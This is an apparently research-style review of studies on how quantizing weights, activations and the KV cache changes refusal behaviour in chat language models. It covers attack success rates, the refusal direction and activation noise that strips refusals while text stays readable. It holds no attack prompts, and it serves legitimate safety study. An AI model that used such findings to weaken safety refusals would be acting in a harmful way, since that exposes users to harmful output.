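Rounding to 4 bits shifted both models more than random errors of the same size did on average. The shifts grew roughly in proportion to the rounding error and changed sign when the error was reversed. Kaya concludes that each shift depends on the specific rounding error and isn't the model's general response to disturbance.

These results are good evidence that the direction of the error matters, but weaker evidence that rounding is an unusually harmful kind of error. The random errors had effects in different directions that average out near zero, but some of those effects were large. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six shifts ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, and the three permuted errors averaged about half the real shift. The intervals reflect uncertainty about the prompts, but six draws give only a rough idea of how much random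 errors vary. Kaya also didn't reverse or scale the random errors, and their effects might respond in the same way as the rounding error's.

The number of bits didn't predict the shift either. At the same 4.5 bits per weight, AWQ raised Qwen2.5-3B's compliance by 4.8 points but left Llama-3.2-3B's almost unchanged (+1.0). General quality didn't predict the shift, since adding half the rounding error to Llama-3.2-3B barely changed the likelihood it assigned to ordinary replies but lowered its compliance with the jailbreak prompts by 5.8 points.

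Kaya also measured the activations along the refusal direction just before each reply. In Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit rounding lowered this component by 0.80 in the prefill test and the mirror raised it by 0.13, as expected if the rounding error weakened refusal along that direction. But one Gaussian error lowered it by 0.66 without making the model more compliant. In the jailbreak test, 4-bit rounding lowered it by 1.42, also without increasing compliance. Weight errors therefore change the activations along the refusal direction, but the size of the change poorly predicted behaviour.

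### Results from other models and tests

*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B with 16-bit weights, 8-bit weights, 4-bit AWQ weights and plain 4-bit weights, using 300 prompts from each of several benchmarks. With plain 4-bit weights, the model went along with 53.7 per cent of deceptive requests on DeceptionBench, up from 42.7 per cent. On SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, compliance rose less, from 14.7 to 19.0 per cent. The model's score for following explicit instructions fell by only one point.

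The group gives no confidence intervals. If the answers are treated as independent samples, deception rose by about 11 ± 8 points and SORRY-Bench compliance by about 4 ± 6, so the rise in deception is probably real, but the rise in compliance could be chance. With AWQ, deception rose by 2.7 points and SORRY-Bench compliance fell by 3.7. In a separate run on 426 SORRY-Bench requests with another judge, plain 4-bit weights raised compliance by 8.2 points.

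In the same study, plain 4-bit weights raised the smaller Qwen3-1.7B's SORRY-Bench compliance from 56.7 to 77.6 per cent, but the share of repetitive, incoherent answers also rose, from 3 to 42 per cent. The model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 41.5 to 9.2 per cent. Quantization had damaged the model's general abilities, so its result doesn't belong in a baseline for refusal.

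Kharinaev and colleagues measured the share of safe answers to 1,067 provocative questions, which counts safe, helpful answers as well as refusals. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 93.1 per cent at 16 bits to 89.5 with 4-bit AWQ and 84.4 with 4-bit QuIP#, a method that transforms the weights to suppress outliers before rounding. Mistral-7B fell from 84.8 per cent to 83.1 with AWQ and 79.5 with QuIP#. Removing the refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score to 63.3 per cent, a drop more than three times as large as the largest of these 4-bit losses.

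The study also tested a third 4-bit method, QUIK, which left Llama's score almost unchanged and cut Mistral's by 8.4 points. The paper presents its experiments as weight-only, but it describes QUIK as also quantizing activations to 8 bits, so the QUIK results can't serve as a weight-only baseline.

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger changes. When the 16-bit and 4-bit models faced the same decoding attack at the same settings, 4-bit weights raised the attack success rate by 4.5 to 17.3 percentage points for Llama-2-7B-Chat and by 5.7 to 7.5 points for Gemma-7B. The 16-bit Llama model already had a success rate between 18.2 and 29.8 per cent on this attack, depending on the setting. The paper's best-known figures suggest that 4-bit AWQ raised Llama's rate from 0.3 to 42.4 per cent, but the first figure comes from an ordinary test of the 16-bit model and the second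 from the decoding attack on the quantized one.

The 8-bit increases in that study, 3.4 to 15.9 points for Llama and 5.6 to 7.3 for Gemma, are hard to explain by rounding. They are nearly as large as the 4-bit increases, even though an 8-bit step is a seventeenth the size of a 4-bit step for the same range of weights. Some other difference between the 16-bit and AWQ models, perhaps in the software that ran them, may account for part of the increase. The other methods in the study fine-tune the model as they quantize it, so they don't isolate the effect of rounding.

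In the broadest test, by contrast, 4-bit weights left attack success unchanged or lowered it in seven of nine chat models (Prasad and Pal, 2026, *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*). The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model to begin with, where attack success rose from 18.5 to 36.0 per cent. Prasad and Pal tested each model at 16 bits, with 8-bit GPTQ weights and with 4-bit AWQ weights. They collected about 322,000 answers across six temperatures, which set how randomly a model picks each token.

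Higher temperature made individual decisions much less stable, but its effects and those of quantization mostly didn't compound. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which tested Llama 3.1 8B without comparing precisions, reports that the flip rate rose from 5.1 per cent at temperature 0 to 23.6 per cent at temperature 1. In Kaya's prefill test with sampling, two runs of the same 16-bit Llama-3.2-3B disagreed on 18.9 per cent of prompts, and a 16-bit run and a 4-bit run disagreed on 19.4 per cent. Almost all of the flips counted between the two precisions would therefore have occurred without quantization.

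### A baseline for 8-bit and 4-bit weights

The table gives changes in unsafe behaviour in percentage points, where positive numbers mean a loss of safety. It leaves out QUIK and the incoherent 1.7B model. Kaya's 4-bit figures are for the default format.

| Study and test | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Kaya, direct requests | – | −2.0 to +2.7 |
| Kaya, prefill test | −1.2 to +0.7 | −1.6 to +6.2 |
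| Kaya, jailbreak test | −1.3 (Llama-3.2-3B) | −10.3 to +3.8 |
| Agnihotri and colleagues, SORRY-Bench | −1.3 | −3.7 to +8.2 |
| Agnihotri and colleagues, DeceptionBench | +4.3 | +2.7 to +11.0 |
| Kharinaev and colleagues, safe answers | – | +1.7 to +8.6 |
| *Q-resafe*, decoding attack | +3.4 to +15.9 | +4.5 to +17.3 |
| Prasad and Pal, attack success | – | No rise in 7 of 9 models; +17.5 in SmolLM3-3B |

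For 8-bit weights, a reasonable baseline is no consistent change, with shifts between about −1 and +4 points. This excludes the decoding attack, where the 8-bit increases reached 15.9 points but are hard to explain by rounding. For 4-bit weights, the baseline is a shift of up to about 11 points in either direction, and often much less, though increases of 17 points have occurred in SmolLM3-3B and under the decoding attack. There may be worse cases. Kaya cites an audit, *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026), in which quantization changed refusal by up to 57 points, but that figure covers 2-bit and 3-bit models as well as AWQ and GPTQ.

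Some cache experiments report a conditional flip rate, which is the share of requests refused before quantization that the model complies with afterwards. Kaya's counts for direct requests give a rough weight-only baseline for comparison, if every answer that the judge didn't label harmful counts as a refusal. With 4-bit weights, Qwen2.5-3B complied with 17 of the about 553 requests that it had refused at 16 bits, or 3.1 per cent. The rate was 0.8 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.2 per cent for Qwen3-4B. In the prefill test, where many more replies are borderline, it was about 15 per cent for Qwen2.5-3B and 13 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B, even though Llama's overall compliance didn't change.

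## Eight-bit activations against four-bit weights on the same models

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) compares three weight-activation methods at W8A8 (SmoothQuant, LLM.int8() and FP8) with two weight-only methods at W4A16 (AWQ and GPTQ) on the same three chat models, Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The W4A16 models save more memory.

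### How the 8-bit methods handle outliers

In *SmoothQuant*, Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022) found that activation outliers were about 100 times larger than most other values, and that a separate scale for each token did little to help. OPT-66B, an older model from Meta, averaged 69.5 per cent accuracy on four tasks at 16 bits and 32.9 per cent with 8-bit activations and a scale per token. With a scale per channel instead, which they could only simulate, it averaged 69.4 per cent.

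SmoothQuant gets much of the benefit of per-channel scales while keeping the integer arithmetic intact. It divides each activation channel by a factor and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor, so the product stays the same:

XW = (X diag(s)⁻¹)(diag(s) W)

s_j = max|X_j|^a / max|W_j|^(1−a)

X_j holds the values of channel j on a set of calibration texts, and W_j holds the weights that multiply that channel. The exponent a sets how much of the outlier moves into the weights. Xiao and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply at a = 1, where all of it moves. They used a = 0.5 for most models and 0.75 for one with more outliers.

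Here is the calculation for two channels with a = 0.5:

| | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest activation | 64 | 1 |
| Largest weight | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Factor s | 8 / 0.5 = 16 | 1 / 0.5 = 2 |
| Largest activation after smoothing | 4 | 0.5 |
| Largest weight after smoothing | 4 | 0.5 |

Before smoothing, a symmetric 8-bit quantizer has a step of 64/127, or 0.50, so an activation of 0.7 in channel B becomes 0.50. After smoothing, the step is 4/127, or 0.031, and the 0.7 enters the quantizer as 0.35 and comes out equivalent to 0.69. However, smoothing makes channel B's weights less precise. The weights in both channels originally had the full 127 levels on each side of zero, but those in channel B now have about 16.

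LLM.int8() separates the outliers instead. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, put every channel that contains a value above a threshold into a set O and split the multiplication in two:

XW ≈ Σ(j in O) X_j W_j at 16 bits + Σ(j not in O) X_j W_j at 8 bits

The paper found that the outlier channels, O, made up only about 0.1 per cent of all channels, so more than 99.9 per cent of the values still went through the 8-bit path. The channels on that path have no extreme values, and each token gets its own dynamic scale.

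FP8's exponent lets it represent small activations accurately alongside large ones. A dynamic scale first adjusts the activations so that the largest matches the format's maximum, which is 448 for E4M3. A value 100 times smaller than the largest then becomes 4.48, where rounding changes it by at most about 6 per cent. An 8-bit integer quantizer would scale the same value to 1.27 and round it to 1, an error of 21 per cent. E4M3 keeps its full relative precision for values down to about 1/28,700 of the largest. Al Hakim and colleagues describe their FP8 method as dynamic but don't specify the format or how many values share a scale.

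### Refusals under the five methods

Three of the study's tests use harmful requests. Do-Not-Answer has 939 instructions that a model should refuse, and a trained classifier labels the answers. HEx-PHI has 300 harmful instructions. The model answers each one under 49 sampling settings, a scoring model selects the worst answer, and a classifier labels that answer as harmful or not. Using the worst answer should reveal small weaknesses that a single answer would miss. MultiJail has 315 unsafe prompts in each of several languages, and a Gemini model labels every answer safe, unsafe or invalid, where invalid means nonsensical or unrelated to the prompt.

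All figures are percentages, and those for Do-Not-Answer and MultiJail are averages over three random seeds. Lower attack success rates and higher rates of safe answers on MultiJail indicate a safer model.

| Model and method | Do-Not-Answer, attack success | HEx-PHI, attack success | MultiJail English, safe | MultiJail English, invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, 16 bits | 5.4 | 9.3 | 92.9 | 0.2 |
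| SmoothQuant (W8A8) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 99.8 |
| LLM.int8() (W8A8) | 7.7 | 9.7 | 93.1 | 0.0 |
| FP8 (W8A8) | 7.7 | 9.3 | 92.4 | 0.1 |
| AWQ (W4A16) | 8.0 | 8.7 | 93.7 | 0.1 |
| GPTQ (W4A16) | 8.3 | 8.7 | 93.4 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 16 bits | 6.1 | 9.7 | 83.3 | 0.3 |
| SmoothQuant (W8A8) | 6.2 | 10.3 | 82.2 | 1.0 |
| LLM.int8() (W8A8) | 5.6 | 8.7 | 83.1 | 1.2 |
| FP8 (W8A8) | 6.5 | 9.7 | 82.3 | 0.8 |
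| AWQ (W4A16) | 6.0 | 9.0 | 80.6 | 1.6 |
| GPTQ (W4A16) | 6.7 | 11.0 | 78.7 | 1.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 16 bits | 3.2 | 12.7 | 87.1 | 0.3 |
| SmoothQuant (W8A8) | 3.6 | 15.3 | 88.4 | 0.1 |
| LLM.int8() (W8A8) | 3.3 | 12.7 | 88.1 | 0.1 |
| FP8 (W8A8) | 3.5 | 12.3 | 86.7 | 0.1 |
| AWQ (W4A16) | 3.6 | 14.0 | 87.7 | 0.0 |
| GPTQ (W4A16) | 3.4 | 15.0 | 87.0 | 0.2 |

Apart from SmoothQuant on Gemma, the changes are small. On Llama, where they are clearest, the three W8A8 methods cut safe answers in English MultiJail by 0.2 to 1.1 points, compared with 2.6 for AWQ and 4.6 for GPTQ. This is the opposite of what the outlier hypothesis predicts, but the evidence is thin. Results for a single Llama model varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 to 4 points, so even GPTQ's drop is less than two standard errors. Part of the loss is also due to incoherence, since about 1.3 of AWQ's 2.6 points came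 from extra invalid answers and 1.5 from extra unsafe ones (the published percentages don't add up exactly).

The worst result for 8-bit activations outside Gemma is SmoothQuant on Qwen, where HEx-PHI attack success rose from 12.7 to 15.3 per cent, or by eight requests out of 300. GPTQ added seven and AWQ four, while the two other W8A8 methods added none. The standard error of such a difference is nearly three percentage points if the two sets of answers are independent.

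Gemma's Do-Not-Answer results look more consistent, since attack success rose by 2.2 to 2.9 points with all four methods that worked, but something besides rounding may have changed between the 16-bit run and the others. The study also measured the gap in log-likelihood between the two sentences in pairs that test for stereotypes. For the French pairs, Gemma's average gap was 13.4 at 16 bits and 8.1 or 8.2 in all four quantized versions. Methods with such different rounding errors shouldn't produce gaps this close to one another and this far from the original. Llama and Qwen show no such pattern. If the 16-bit Gemma ran with different software or in a different number format, the rise on Do-Not-Answer may have little to do with quantization.

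Al Hakim and colleagues also conclude that quantization damages safety more in Korean and Arabic than in English. With GPTQ, Llama's safe answers in Arabic fell from 31.9 to 15.3 per cent, the largest drop in the study outside the Gemma failure. But its unsafe answers also fell, from 21.4 to 15.2 per cent, while invalid answers rose from 46.0 to 68.8 per cent. The model had become worse at writing Arabic rather than more willing to help with harmful requests. Gemma's Korean results are better evidence of a loss of safety. Its unsafe answers rose by 4.1 points with AWQ and 5.7 with GPTQ, compared with 1.1 with FP8 and 1.4 with LLM.int8().

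Even at 16 bits, nearly half or more of Llama's answers in Korean and in Arabic were invalid, so they are a poor test of refusal. All five methods can still be compared on Llama's English answers and Qwen's answers in all three languages. On average across these four sets, the share of unsafe answers changed by −0.6 points with LLM.int8(), +0.3 with FP8, +0.5 with SmoothQuant, +0.8 with AWQ and +2.4 with GPTQ.

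### SmoothQuant's failure on Gemma

SmoothQuant raised Gemma's attack success from 5.4 to 100 per cent on Do-Not-Answer and from 9.3 to 100 per cent on HEx-PHI. Without the table's last column, these increases would seem to be the largest safety failure in this literature.

The MultiJail and AlpacaEval results show that Gemma had stopped producing usable text. On MultiJail, the judge labelled 99.8 per cent of the English answers, 99.7 per cent of the Korean and 98.8 per cent of the Arabic as invalid. It labelled none of them unsafe. On AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary instruction-following in which a judge compares two models' answers, Gemma's win rate fell from 60.2 to 0.2 per cent. A model that had lost only its refusals would have given harmful answers on MultiJail and kept most of its win rate.

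Harm classifiers often label gibberish harmless, but the two used here labelled it harmful. The HEx-PHI classifier can output only yes or no, and it labelled Gemma's output harmful for all 300 instructions even though the classifier's own instructions exclude vague or very short answers. Al Hakim and colleagues recognized the problem and left this combination out of their later analysis. Anyone who takes the attack success rates from the results table and skips the MultiJail columns could easily mistake Gemma's incoherent output for a collapse of refusal.

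For the cause, they point to work by Yang, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Mitigating Quantization Errors Due to Activation Spikes in GLU-Based LLMs*. In most current models, the feed-forward block multiplies the vectors from its gate and up projections entry by entry before the down projection:

h = φ(x W_gate) ⊙ (x W_up)

output = h W_down

The multiplication can produce very large numbers. If both vectors reach 30 in the same position, h reaches 900 there. Yang and colleagues found such spikes in the inputs to down projections in early and late layers, but only for a few tokens, such as the marker that opens a text or the first line break. In models without gates, these inputs were much more uniform.

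SmoothQuant was built for outlier channels, not for spikes in one or two tokens. With one scale for the whole tensor, a spike of 1,000 makes the 8-bit step 7.9, so every value smaller than 3.9 in magnitude rounds to zero in all the other tokens. Smoothing could make this worse because the factor s_j depends on the largest value in the channel, so a spike in a single calibration token would shrink that channel for every other token.

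To measure the damage, Yang and colleagues ranked the modules in each model by how far their largest token exceeded the median token, then quantized the inputs of only four modules at a time. Quantizing the top four raised Gemma-7B's perplexity from 10.85 to 85.83, while quantizing four from the middle of the ranking raised it to 10.94 and the bottom four to 10.87. Quantizing the top four raised Mistral-7B's perplexity from 8.35 to 69.45, but LLaMA-2-7B's only from 7.37 to 11.77.

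They also tested SmoothQuant on LLaMA-2, with one activation scale per tensor. The 7B model's average accuracy on four tasks was 69.6 per cent at 16 bits, 62.1 with plain W8A8 and 61.1 with SmoothQuant, so the smoothing didn't help. When they left the inputs of 17 of the model's 128 modules at 16 bits, SmoothQuant's accuracy returned to 69.7 per cent. This worked less well on Gemma, which they attribute to its gate using a different function φ from the other models'.

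Spikes are therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the Gemma failure. Al Hakim and colleagues didn't measure the broken model's activations, and a software fault could also have produced nonsense. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B also have gated layers, but neither broke under SmoothQuant.

### Critical weight protection

The study's own remedy keeps the most safety-relevant weights at 16 bits. For each weight θ, it computes

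score(θ) = I_safe(θ) − β · I_gen(θ)

where I is the average squared gradient of the model's loss. A large squared gradient means that small changes to the weight affect the loss strongly. I_safe uses harmful requests from AdvBench, and I_gen uses ordinary instructions. The method adds a similar score for fairness, keeps the top 60 per cent of weights at 16 bits, and rounds the rest to 4 bits with AWQ.

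The results are hard to interpret, because protecting weights from rounding should at best restore the 16-bit model's behaviour. Llama's safe answers in English MultiJail rose to 90.3 per cent, above the 16-bit model's 83.3 per cent. In Korean, 66.1 per cent of its answers were safe, compared with 15.2 per cent for the 16-bit model. Since 58.1 per cent of the 16-bit model's Korean answers were invalid, the partly quantized model must have written far more coherent Korean. The study doesn't explain why it did better than the 16-bit model.

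Keeping 60 per cent of the weights at 16 bits and the other 40 per cent at 4 also uses a lot of memory. The average is 11.2 bits per weight, which saves 30 per cent of the weight memory, while any of the W8A8 methods saves about half. Al Hakim and colleagues also tried keeping only 20 per cent of the weights at 16 bits, which averages 6.4 bits. Llama's attack success rate on Do-Not-Answer was then 4.8 per cent, still below the 16-bit model's 6.1 per cent.

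### Multiple-choice tests of safety

Al Hakim and colleagues include SafetyBench in their safety results, a set of 11,434 multiple-choice questions about safe behaviour that a model can answer correctly without refusing anything. GPTQ cut Llama's accuracy on SafetyBench from 76.5 to 34.7 per cent but barely changed attack success against the model on Do-Not-Answer.

Kharinaev and colleagues checked what SafetyBench measures by running it on Llama-3.1-8B and on a copy with the refusal direction removed. Both models scored 73.9 per cent on average, even though removing that direction had made Llama's answers to open questions much less safe.

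This limits the use of *Evaluating Quantized Large Language Models* (2024), an early study with unusually wide coverage in which Li, Ning and colleagues tested quantization of weights, activations and the KV cache. A summary by Kharinaev and colleagues lists LLaMA-2, Mistral and Mixtral models with weights from 8 bits down to 2, activations at 8 and 4 bits in several combinations, and cache quantization. That would be close to the comparison needed here, but neither of the safety-related tests in the summary involves refusing a harmful request. Adversarial GLUE, listed under ethics, rewrites ordinary language-understanding questions to trip the model up, and TruthfulQA checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Both were multiple-choice. According to the summary, the study found no clear link between quantization and adversarial robustness.

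### Dynamic scales or more bits

Al Hakim and colleagues conclude that dynamic quantization is more stable than static quantization. They class FP8 and LLM.int8() as dynamic, and SmoothQuant, AWQ and GPTQ as static. To compare methods, they average the changes on six safety measures, including SafetyBench and all three languages of MultiJail, with signs set so that a negative number means a loss. The table shows the same average, calculated from their published results.

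| Method | Weights | Activations | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM.int8() | 8 bits | 8 bits, dynamic | −0.8 | +0.4 |
| FP8 | 8 bits | 8 bits, dynamic | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| SmoothQuant | 8 bits | 8 bits, classed as static | −1.7 | −0.6 |
| AWQ | 4 bits | 16 bits | −2.6 | −1.1 |
| GPTQ | 4 bits | 16 bits | −12.2 | −3.5 |

The ranking fits Al Hakim and colleagues' conclusion, but it fits the number of weight bits equally well, since every 8-bit method ranks above both 4-bit methods on both models. Only SmoothQuant could separate the two explanations, and its results are closer to those of the dynamic methods than to those of GPTQ. Al Hakim and colleagues describe its stability on these models as almost the same as that of FP8 and LLM.int8(). GPTQ's very low score on Llama is also weak evidence about refusal, because SafetyBench and the mostly invalid Korean and Arabic answers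 account for 91 per cent of it.

The labels are also a problem. AWQ and GPTQ leave activations at 16 bits, so they have no activation scales, static or dynamic. Xiao and colleagues describe three versions of SmoothQuant, two of which use dynamic activation scales. Al Hakim and colleagues don't report which version they ran, so their study may contain no static activation scales.

The number of values that share a scale seems to matter more than when the scale is computed. In LLaMA-2 models, Yang and colleagues found that W8A8 with a dynamic scale per token lost almost no accuracy. One scale per tensor clearly reduced accuracy whether it was dynamic or static, though static was worse. The Gemma results fit this pattern. LLM.int8() gives each token its own scale and keeps outlier channels at 16 bits, so a spike in one token can't cause the values in other tokens to be rounded to zero.

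The study didn't include a W8A16 model, which would have shown how much of the gap comes from the weights. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) tested that format on ten models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. With activations kept at 16 bits, models with 4-bit weights changed their behaviour four to six times as often as models with 8-bit weights. Weight precision alone can therefore produce the kind of gap that Al Hakim and colleagues attribute to dynamic scales. But Hua and colleagues measured social bias, and refusals might respond differently. Most of the changes were in answers the model had been uncertain about, and they went in both directions, much like the borderline refusals in Kaya's tests.

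The formats differ less on accuracy tests. Kurtić and colleagues found that the Llama-3.1 family lost essentially no accuracy with FP8 weights and activations. Well-tuned 8-bit integers lost about 1 to 3 per cent, and 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations did about as well as 8-bit integers. In the five-method study, Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval was 66.8 per cent at 16 bits and between 65.8 and 72.1 per cent after quantization, so the model could still follow English instructions under every method.

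Comparing the W8A8 models with their 16-bit originals is more informative here than comparing them with the 4-bit-weight versions. A W8A8 model has errors from both its 8-bit weights and its 8-bit activations. On Llama and Qwen, the two together changed the share of unsafe answers in the usable MultiJail sets by about half a point on average. Unless the two kinds of error canceled out, 8-bit activations had little effect on refusal in these models, though a loss of two or three points could have gone unnoticed.

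## Errors in the activations alone, with the weights untouched

In *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) rounded only the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Rounding them to 8 bits raised the attack success rate from 0.19 per cent to between 33 and 42 per cent. This is a far larger change than Al Hakim and colleagues found when they rounded both the weights and the activations of a Llama-3.1-8B model.

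The study examines activation approximation, which replaces exact activations with slightly inaccurate ones that take less computation. Quantization is one way to do this. The study tested seven techniques from three families on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only two of the seven are quantizers. It then added artificial noise to the activations of ten chat models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the results for the other nine come only from this noise.

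### Three sources of activation error

Zhang and colleagues write the feed-forward block as

MLP(e) = α(e · W_up) · W_down

where e is the block's input and α is the activation function, a nonlinear function such as GELU. An approximation adds an error before each matrix:

MLP_ε(e) = (α((e + ε_up) · W_up) + ε_down) · W_down

Polynomial replacement is for private inference, in which a server runs a model on encrypted text that it can't read. Functions such as GELU and layer normalization are very slow under encryption, so the server replaces them with polynomials. BOLT approximates GELU with a three-piece polynomial, while BumbleBee and NEXUS use four pieces. The error is the difference between the original function and its polynomial.

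Sparsification sets small activations to zero, so the GPU can skip loading the weights that would multiply them. TEAL, the method tested here, chooses a threshold so that a given share of the activations falls below it. Each zeroed activation has an error equal to its original value, and the larger activations have no error.

A poster by Zhang and colleagues gives an example of "4-bit" quantization in which 1.4, 3.2 and −7.5 become the integers 3, 6 and −15, which are then converted back to 1.5, 3.0 and −7.5. But the integers from −15 to 15 make 31 levels, and four bits can represent only 16. A symmetric 4-bit quantizer, with seven levels on each side of zero, would turn the 1.4 into 1.07. The paper's formula also uses the range from −15 to 15, so if the experiments did too, their 4-bit results are closer to 5 bits.

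The group recorded the errors on ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The errors had a mean of zero and a single peak. They roughly followed a Gaussian distribution before W_up and a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, before W_down. For TEAL, the distribution is cut off at the threshold.

### Quantized activations in Llama-3.1-8B

The two quantizers were SmoothQuant and OmniQuant. Both normally round weights too, but according to the paper, the weights stayed at 16 bits to exclude the effect of weight quantization, so the tested formats were W16A8 and W16A4. SmoothQuant still moves outliers into the weights, but this doesn't increase their rounding error as it usually would, because the weights aren't rounded. *OmniQuant* (2023) also describes a component that learns how far to clip the range of the weights before rounding them, which has no use here.

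Zhang and colleagues sent the model the AdvBench requests and classified its answers with the HarmBench classifier, a fine-tuned version of Llama-2-13B. The classifier sometimes labelled an answer harmful because it sounded willing, even when it contained no harmful help, so they trained the classifier further on 120 answers they had labelled by hand. They don't report how accurate it was after retraining. They measured utility by perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles.

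The error columns give the standard deviation of the Gaussian before W_up and the scale of the Laplace distribution before W_down.

| Method | Attack success (%) | Perplexity | Error before W_up | Error before W_down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (16 bits) | 0.19 | 8.05 | – | – |
| SmoothQuant, 8 bits | 41.92 | 9.56 | 0.027 | 0.019 |
| SmoothQuant, 4 bits | 55.19 | 10.35 | 0.035 | 0.024 |
| OmniQuant, 8 bits | 33.46 | 9.85 | 0.029 | 0.028 |
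| OmniQuant, 4 bits | 47.11 | 10.79 | 0.036 | 0.037 |
| TEAL, 10% sparsity | 5.00 | 8.05 | – | – |
| TEAL, 25% sparsity | 28.85 | 8.09 | – | – |
| TEAL, 50% sparsity | 57.12 | 8.57 | – | – |
| TEAL, 90% sparsity | 0.02 | 206.47 | – | – |
| Iron | 58.07 | 43.74 | 0.064 | 0.049 |
| BOLT | 35.76 | 15.81 | 0.042 | 0.036 |
| BumbleBee | 20.56 | 11.28 | 0.026 | 0.018 |
| NEXUS | 21.15 | 12.93 | 0.031 | 0.014 |

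With SmoothQuant at 8 bits, the model gave harmful answers to 218 of the 520 requests, compared with only 1 at 16 bits. In Al Hakim and colleagues' tests, SmoothQuant at W8A8, which also rounds the weights, raised Llama's attack success rate by less than one percentage point. Rounding the weights is very unlikely to reverse an increase of about 40 points, so the two studies must differ in some other way.

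One possible difference is how coarse the activation scales were. Perplexity rose by 19 per cent with SmoothQuant at 8 bits and by 22 per cent with OmniQuant, which is a lot for 8-bit activations. In *MCAP* (2026), the smaller Llama-3.2-1B had a perplexity of 17.51 on 12,800 tokens of WikiText-2 with both W4A16 and W4A8. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many activations shared a scale. If they used one scale for a whole tensor, as the coarsest version of SmoothQuant does, that could explain part of the rise, since Yang and colleagues also saw accuracy fall with such coarse scales.

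The recorded errors are also hard to explain, because they grew by a factor of only about 1.3 from 8 bits to 4. With the quantization range unchanged, they should grow by a factor of about 17, or about 8 with the paper's 31 levels. Most of the 8-bit error must therefore come from something other than the number of bits.

The errors before W_down also look too large to come from rounding alone. The distributions fitted for TEAL imply that the activations there have a Laplace scale of 0.024. Rounding to the nearest level can't change a value by more than its distance from zero, provided that zero is one of the levels and nothing is clipped. But OmniQuant's 8-bit errors have a larger scale, 0.028. The recorded errors may include errors carried over from earlier layers, the two sets of measurements may come from different layers, or the software may have a fault. The group released its code as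 *Artifact* (2025), with a script for repeating the safety tests, so other researchers could check.

The prompt format may have made the models more sensitive to activation errors. Zhang and colleagues used one generic instruction template for all ten models instead of the chat format each developer used in training. Llama-3.1-8B still refused nearly everything at 16 bits, but the unfamiliar format could have made its refusals easier to disrupt.

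These doubts limit what the study adds to the comparison with weight-only quantization. It isolates activation error better than any W8A8 test, and its increases of 33 to 55 points are well above the typical shifts of up to about 11 points with 4-bit weights. But the group didn't test rounding only the weights under the same conditions, and it tested real quantizers on just one model. A W16A8 model also saves almost no memory and can't use 8-bit integer arithmetic. The results are good evidence that badly rounded activations can remove refusals from a model that still writes readable text, but weak evidence that the 8-bit activations operators use do so.

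The results for polynomials and sparsification can't fill this gap. BumbleBee's errors were almost the same size as those of 8-bit SmoothQuant and had the same fitted shapes, yet its attack success rate was half as high and its perplexity was higher. The effect on refusal must therefore depend on something the fitted distributions leave out, such as which channels the errors fall in. For the polynomial methods, the paper also gives a theoretically equivalent noise, which is further from a direct test.

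Of the other methods, sparsification most closely mimics the damage that outliers are supposed to cause, because it removes small values and keeps large ones. At 25 per cent sparsity, TEAL set entries smaller than 0.11 to zero before W_up. If outliers stretched a quantizer's step to 0.22, it would round the same entries to zero. Attack success rose to 28.85 per cent while perplexity barely changed, which suggests that refusal in this model depends partly on small activations. A quantizer would also round the larger entries, so its total effect could be different.

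### Safety and utility under increasing noise

Zhang and colleagues conclude that activation approximation makes models lose safety before utility. The quantized models are not a clear example of this, because their perplexity also rose, by 19 to 34 per cent, when attack success rose. TEAL at 25 per cent sparsity is a better example.

Most of the evidence comes from the ten models with artificial noise. The group gradually increased the noise and tracked both measures. Attack success usually rose to a peak, then fell as the answers turned into repeated words or symbols. The group calls the noise level at the peak the "most vulnerable approximation." Because they selected this level for having the worst result, it indicates how bad the damage can get rather than how much a typical quantizer does.

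The table gives the results for five models with noise before W_up.

| Model | Attack success, 16 bits (%) | Attack success at peak (%) | Perplexity, 16 bits | Perplexity at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.34 | 56.73 | 7.84 | 7.91 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.00 | 37.48 | 5.74 | 5.81 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 34.61 | 73.18 | 6.13 | 6.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.19 | 69.23 | 8.05 | 14.79 |
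| Phi-3-Mini-Instruct | 0.00 | 82.61 | 6.71 | 24.79 |

For the first three models, refusals disappeared while perplexity hardly changed. The paper's best-known figure, however, is the rise to 69.23 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. Perplexity rose by 84 per cent in that case, although the paper's introduction describes the effect on utility as almost nil. The 69.23 per cent figure also comes from noise added before W_up, so it shouldn't be quoted as a result for quantization.

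The judge seems to have counted gibberish as a failed attack, since attack success fell at high noise levels and was almost zero for TEAL at 90 per cent sparsity, where perplexity exceeded 200. High attack success in this study therefore probably means readable harmful answers, unlike the 100 per cent rates that Al Hakim and colleagues recorded for the broken Gemma model. However, perplexity on Wikipedia text is a limited measure of utility, and the group didn't test whether the noisy models could still follow ordinary instructions.

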